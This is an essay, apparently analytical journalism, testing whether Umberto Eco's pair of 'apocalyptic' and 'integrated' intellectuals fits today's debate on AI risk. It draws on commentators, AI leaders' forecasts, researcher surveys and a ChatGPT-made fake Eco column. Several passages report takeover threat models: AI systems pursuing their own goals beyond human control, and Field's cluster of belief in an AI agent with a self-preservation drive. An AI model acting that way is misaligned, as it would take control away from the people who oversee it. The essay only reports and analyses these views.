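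The inference fails even if the list is correct, because a meteorite can't do any of these things either, and the part about abstract thought has become much less plausible since April 2024. López Blanco then tells anyone who wants to know the limits of AI to listen to the end of Wagner's *Tristan und Isolde*, with Birgit Nilsson singing and Georg Solti conducting. He isn't hostile to AI, which he calls one of the great advances of civilisation. Still, a defence of high art against a vulgar machine is much closer to Eco's apocalyptic than a prediction of extinction is.

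López Blanco uses only the first term of the pair and does not mention Eco. The essayist in Telos names both camps and Eco, and writes about work, schools and health. A columnist in Desde Abajo starts from a different idea of Eco's, his expectation that "internet culture" would belong to a particular place, and disputes it with figures such as China's 1.11 billion users and India's 806 million. Few of these Spanish-language articles mention catastrophic risk, and those that mention it do so to dismiss it.

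The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi, who directs the Digital Ethics Center at Yale, dismisses the theory of an AI apocalypse in other terms. In a December 2026 interview, he attributes it to disinformation, propaganda, interests and greed (Instituto Humanitas Unisinos, *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda*, 2026). He accepts that AI brings a "surprising" change but objects to calling it intelligence. In September, he had told the Argentine newspaper *Perfil* that we should not try to slow AI down and should adopt it intelligently and critically (Fontevecchia, 2026). He describes AI as agency without intelligence, because it acts and produces effects without understanding anything.

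Floridi's four causes would explain why people spread the theory, but they don't show whether it is true. His own definition makes the theory harder to dismiss than he suggests. A system that can act on the world without understanding what it is doing is not obviously safer than one that understands, because concern about AI risk depends only on the system's actions and their effects.

### The column Eco did not write

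Mangano ended his essay by calling the ability to laugh, and to make others laugh, the real bulwark of our species. Six months later, a joke made with ChatGPT fooled a good part of Italy's cultural world. It was a fake page from the weekly *L'Espresso*, numbered 114 and dated 11 April 2010, with an instalment of Eco's regular column, "La bustina di Minerva", titled "The machine that will have read everything". A post that circulated with it began by saying that Eco had already understood everything, or almost everything, about AI.

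The news site *Open* checked the page on 2 October 2026. According to Zazoom's *La Bustina di Minerva di Umberto Eco sull’AI generata con l’AI* (2026), *Open* found that *L'Espresso* had not published the text, that the image came from an OpenAI tool, and that the page was satire. Many readers had believed it, and Zazoom's *Metti un falso Eco dentro una Bustina* (2026) counts people who had known Eco personally among them. The fake column included the claim that making a good fake requires knowing the real thing very well.

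The author was Ciro Ascione, whom *Falso d'autore* (Maiolica, 2026) presents as one of Italy's best-known internet hoaxers. Ermes Maiolica, another hoaxer, had invented an endorsement by Eco of the Yes side in Italy's constitutional referendum in 2016, a few months after Eco's death. In an interview with *la Repubblica*, excerpted in Zazoom's *Io autore del falso Eco* (2026), Ascione explained why he had made the fake and said that he teaches young people to make fakes because it helps them.

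Vetere (2026), in *Eco contraffatto*, points out that Italians call a coin false but a handbag counterfeit, and chooses the second word for this Eco. The word suits the column because a counterfeit bag, unlike a false coin, is still usable, and a reader could still find the column sensible after learning who had made it. But the reader could no longer see it as a prophecy, since describing a language model in 2026 takes no foresight.

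Eco's real remarks on computers are more modest. The 1964 book contains the passage on the "electronic brain" that Pinto criticises, and also an essay on science fiction that, as Galofaro notes, uses Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as its example. Eco read such stories as educational allegories and thought critics could fairly judge them by their message. In his novel *Foucault's Pendulum* (1988), three editors use a computer to shuffle scraps of occult lore into a secret history, and other people believe it, with fatal results. In a genuine "Bustina" of 1994, he joked that the Macintosh was Catholic and Microsoft's DOS was Protestant.

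None of these describes a program that learns to write from vast amounts of text. The novel comes closest, but there the danger comes from readers who mistake recombined text for a revelation. *Open*'s fact-check was almost exactly the kind of page Eco had wanted newspapers to publish, and nine days later Maiolica was still describing the fake column as viral.

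## What the pair leaves out of the debate on AI risk

Eco's apocalyptic judges a culture that already exists. Elémire Zolla, for example, had seen the television and magazines he condemned as worthless. "Doomer" is an informal and often hostile English word for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. A doomer is forecasting something that may never happen. A person can hold either view without the other. Someone may find chatbot prose dreary and corrupting without expecting a catastrophe, while someone who happily uses chatbots all day may fear the AI systems that will replace them.

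The two claims also need different evidence. No event could have proved Zolla wrong, because he was judging television's worth, but events can at least partly test a forecast. In Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. A year without a takeover would not refute him, since he considers that outcome much more likely. But he also gave a forecast that is easier to check, putting the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down.

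People who put the risk from AI at 10% usually want to reduce it. In this they are closer to Günther Anders when he campaigned against the atomic bomb than when he despaired over television.

"Integrated" fits the debate on AI no better than "apocalyptic" does. Eco's integrated intellectual seldom theorised, whereas AI "boosters", who promote the technology and expect mainly benefits from it, often publish manifestos. An engineer who adds a chatbot to a bank's website without much thought is closer to Eco's description, but hardly anyone in the debate quotes such engineers.

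### Four questions and five people

Four yes-or-no questions about AI allow sixteen combinations of answers: whether it will soon exceed human experts, whether a catastrophe is likely, whether its present use is mostly good, and whether developers should slow down. Eco's pair covers only two positions. The apocalyptic expects catastrophe, dislikes present use and wants a slowdown, while the integrated person gives the opposite answer on all three. The pair doesn't separate people by when they expect very capable AI, since doomers and boosters often agree that it is coming soon.

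Some of the other combinations are probably rare, but few are absurd. For example, a person could think catastrophe is likely and still oppose slowing down AI development because they expect a less careful rival to build the technology first.

Christiano helped invent the technique of training language models on human feedback, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant AI systems would pursue their own goals, and a person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military. Speaking to Patel as a private citizen, he argued that the AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Yet he hopes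 that AI systems will themselves work out how to control superintelligence.

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells some of the most capable AI models. According to Semafor, he wrote in January 2026 that AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything" and that disaster was plausible but not inevitable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". In September he said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026).

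The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait than either of them. He also co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work across the economy, so his forecast doesn't seem to come from caution about the technology.

The linguist Emily Bender helped coin the term "stochastic parrot". In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that AI is overhyped and already doing harm, and that doomers and boosters share the same exaggerated view of what it can do. Bender wants the companies regulated, but when a 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause, she and her co-authors on the parrot paper criticised it for adding to the hype.

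The investor Marc Andreessen is still the clearest case of a declared accelerationist. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) embraced the word and said that slowing AI would lead to deaths. A few months earlier, he had argued that it is a category error to think a machine would decide to kill us, because machines have no wants.

The table uses "likely" to mean a chance of at least one in ten. If the word meant "more likely than not", Amodei's answer would change to no, and he would be warning about a catastrophe he doesn't expect.

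| | Better than experts soon? | Catastrophe at least 10% likely? | Present use mostly good? | Slow down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Quite possibly | Yes | Probably yes | Yes |
| Amodei | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Erdil | No | Unclear | Probably yes | Probably no |
| Bender | No | No | No | Regulate, but not for fear of takeover |
| Andreessen | Gives no date | No | Yes | No |

The "probably" entries are inferences from what these people have chosen to work on, but a person can work in an industry while disliking much of it.

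Under Eco's pair, Bender and Christiano both count as apocalyptic. Mangano sorts people this way when he groups those who see AI as a parrot with those who see it as a Terminator. But Bender and Christiano disagree about how capable the machines will soon be and whether a takeover is a serious possibility. Bender is closer to Andreessen on what the machine is, since both deny that it has aims of its own. Bender and Andreessen disagree about who benefits from it, which Eco would have thought the more interesting question.

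Like Amodei and Christiano, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, fits both labels. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls him a leading proponent of AI acceleration. But after a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face in summer 2026, he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. In September he backed Amodei's call to slow down and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

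Some of this may be hypocrisy or marketing, but the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline offers another explanation. Each company may want all of them to slow down, yet fear being the only one to do it. An executive in that position would build quickly while asking for a general slowdown, without contradiction. This would also explain why Amodei wanted a waiver from US antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. Eco's two labels describe attitudes, so they leave out this coordination problem.

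### What surveys of researchers show

The views of five well-known people can't show how common such mixtures are. The best-known evidence is now three years old. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

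About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48%, or roughly a third of everyone who answered, still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. Grace and colleagues concluded that an axis running from optimism to pessimism could not represent these views. Opinions on pace also fell into more than two groups. About 35% of those asked preferred slower progress over the next five years, 38% preferred faster progress, and 27% preferred the current speed.

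The method probably produced some of the overlap. If a form has a box for each outcome and the answers must add up to 100, an unsure respondent may put a little in every box. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions came from a "doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics also stayed away, the reported share who worry about extinction is too high. But both objections affect the percentages more than the main result, because only a very large bias could make two clearly separate camps produce these answers.

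Researchers' forecasts also changed quickly. In the 2022 survey, their combined forecast was an even chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2060. A year later, Grace and colleagues found that the date had moved to 2047. Views on risk may have shifted since then too.

A newer survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), is based on 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024. Respondents named, in their own words, the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while malicious use, misuse and misinformation each drew about 10%.

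This result is compatible with that of Grace and colleagues, who asked different questions. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues take their result as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives. It shows what researchers worry about, but it doesn't measure how probable they think a catastrophe is.

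Their finding that fits the pair least well concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable). Believing AGI inevitable therefore goes with both more enthusiasm for speed and more fear, so it doesn't place a person in either camp. These are differences between groups, and they don't show that the same individuals were both eager and afraid.

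O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise a study by Bao, Calice and Brossard, who sorted 2,352 AI scientists into five profiles. The largest, at 41%, was "ambivalent", seeing both high risks and high benefits. Another 29% were "ambiguous", 21% positive, 9.5% sceptical and almost none indifferent. If we treat the positive and the sceptical as Eco's two camps, they make up about 30% of the scientists and about 30% of the public, although among the public the sceptics far outnumber the positive.

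The main evidence on the other side comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 experts that found two clusters of belief. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) One is the belief that AI is a controllable tool, that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. The other is the belief that AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Respondents' views on when to build AGI correlated with the cluster they were closer to. Reading a short passage about AI risk barely changed anyone's views, which Field takes as a sign of settled worldviews.

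Field's result supports a dichotomy. It suggests that the four questions above are not independent and that very few people will hold some of the sixteen combinations of answers. The economics paper *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further and describes the result as two "polarized camps" of experts.

That goes beyond what the data show. Field found that certain beliefs tend to go together, which doesn't mean that people fall into two groups. He linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Safety researchers, around ten people at most, answered several statements very differently from everyone else and may have produced much of the pattern. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate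 those risks. Unless quite different people answered the two items, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both, though Field puts them in different clusters.

Field's clusters also cut across Eco's labels. One of his respondents wrote that the pressing risk was not an evil AI but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". That respondent sees AI as a tool but is very far from Eco's integrated intellectual. If experts do divide into two camps, they divide over whether AI is a tool or an agent, and people in either camp can be optimistic or pessimistic.

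### Whether the technology has to stay

Eco moved past the two camps by asking what people could do with media that industrial society had made impossible to remove. The premise that the technology can't be removed seems about as safe for present-day chatbots as it was for television, since some developers have published their models for anyone to download and nobody can collect all the copies. But the dispute about AI risk is mostly over systems that nobody has built yet, and it is odd to describe those as impossible to remove.

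Applied to AI, Eco's approach passes over the question of whether to build superintelligence at all. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* addresses that question by proposing that states agree not to build it yet. It says that halting the race would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. The word "premature" leaves room for building superintelligence later.

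Other people accept part of the premise. Amodei has called the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI*, 2026). Five months later, Felstead (2026) discussed an essay in which the Anthropic Institute favoured keeping open the option of slowing or temporarily halting the most advanced work. Amodei himself wrote that the usual safety proposals, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports, "are not enough". This position is consistent if the technology is certain to arrive but its date can still change. Christiano's proposed pause is conditional on better security. Without it, he thinks China could steal the systems halfway through, after which the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

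AI researchers disagree about inevitability too. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest did neither.

Eco's method also depends on being able to try again after a failure. He could change his mind about reforming the media from inside, as he did between 1964 and 1977, because a failed reform leaves the viewers where they were and someone can try another. If Christiano is right about what a takeover would involve, no one could try again after it. Someone who takes that possibility seriously has a reason to settle whether to build the system before asking how to use it well, and this reason has nothing to do with nostalgia or contempt for the public.

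It doesn't follow that a ban is wise. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, has put the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, and on that estimate a ban would give up large benefits for nothing. Eco's habit of asking who supplies a thing and for whose profit also applies to bans, since an agreement that stops newcomers could protect the present leaders. So his replacement question still works if it is widened to allow "don't build it" as an answer. He didn't include that answer for television, and by 1964 he had little reason to.

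### The pair as a description of tone

A defender of the pair could reply that this is too much to expect of it. Eco was describing how intellectuals talk in public, and the two words are still rather good for that. Amodei's complaint about "doomerism" is largely about tone. According to SiliconANGLE, he thinks it peaked in 2023 and 2024 and often came in exaggerated language. He shares much of the doomers' forecast, so a list of beliefs would not explain why he wants to keep his distance from them, but the word "apocalyptic" does, because it describes their tone.

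The pair is also useful for reading headlines. Patel titled his interview "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government". A day later, Constantin (2026) used a headline that gave the number instead, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Both are fair to what Christiano said, but the first is much closer to prophecy, and many readers will have seen only the headline.

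Tone is a poor guide to content, however, and a reader who sorted the five people by tone would put both Christiano and Andreessen in the wrong camp. Christiano writes dryly about the possible end of human control. Andreessen, the most optimistic of the five, predicts abundance in his manifesto, but he also names enemies and treats delay as deadly, so he sounds the most like a preacher.

The pair is probably most useful when it prompts us to ask what a speaker gains from a position, as Eco did with his scholar of Salamanca. An executive who warns that his product could end civilisation is also telling investors that no product matters more. But an investor who laughs at the warning also has money at stake, and a critic who dismisses them both gets to look like the only one who wasn't fooled.

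Whether a proposal goes against the speaker's own interests is a better test of sincerity than tone. When critics of regulation attacked Amodei in August 2026, he answered that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that put the leading AI companies at a disadvantage (Fortune, 2026). Anyone can check that claim against the text of the proposals. If the claim is true, it is evidence against the charge that the warnings are only marketing, though a rule that burdens every large developer may still benefit one that has prepared for it.
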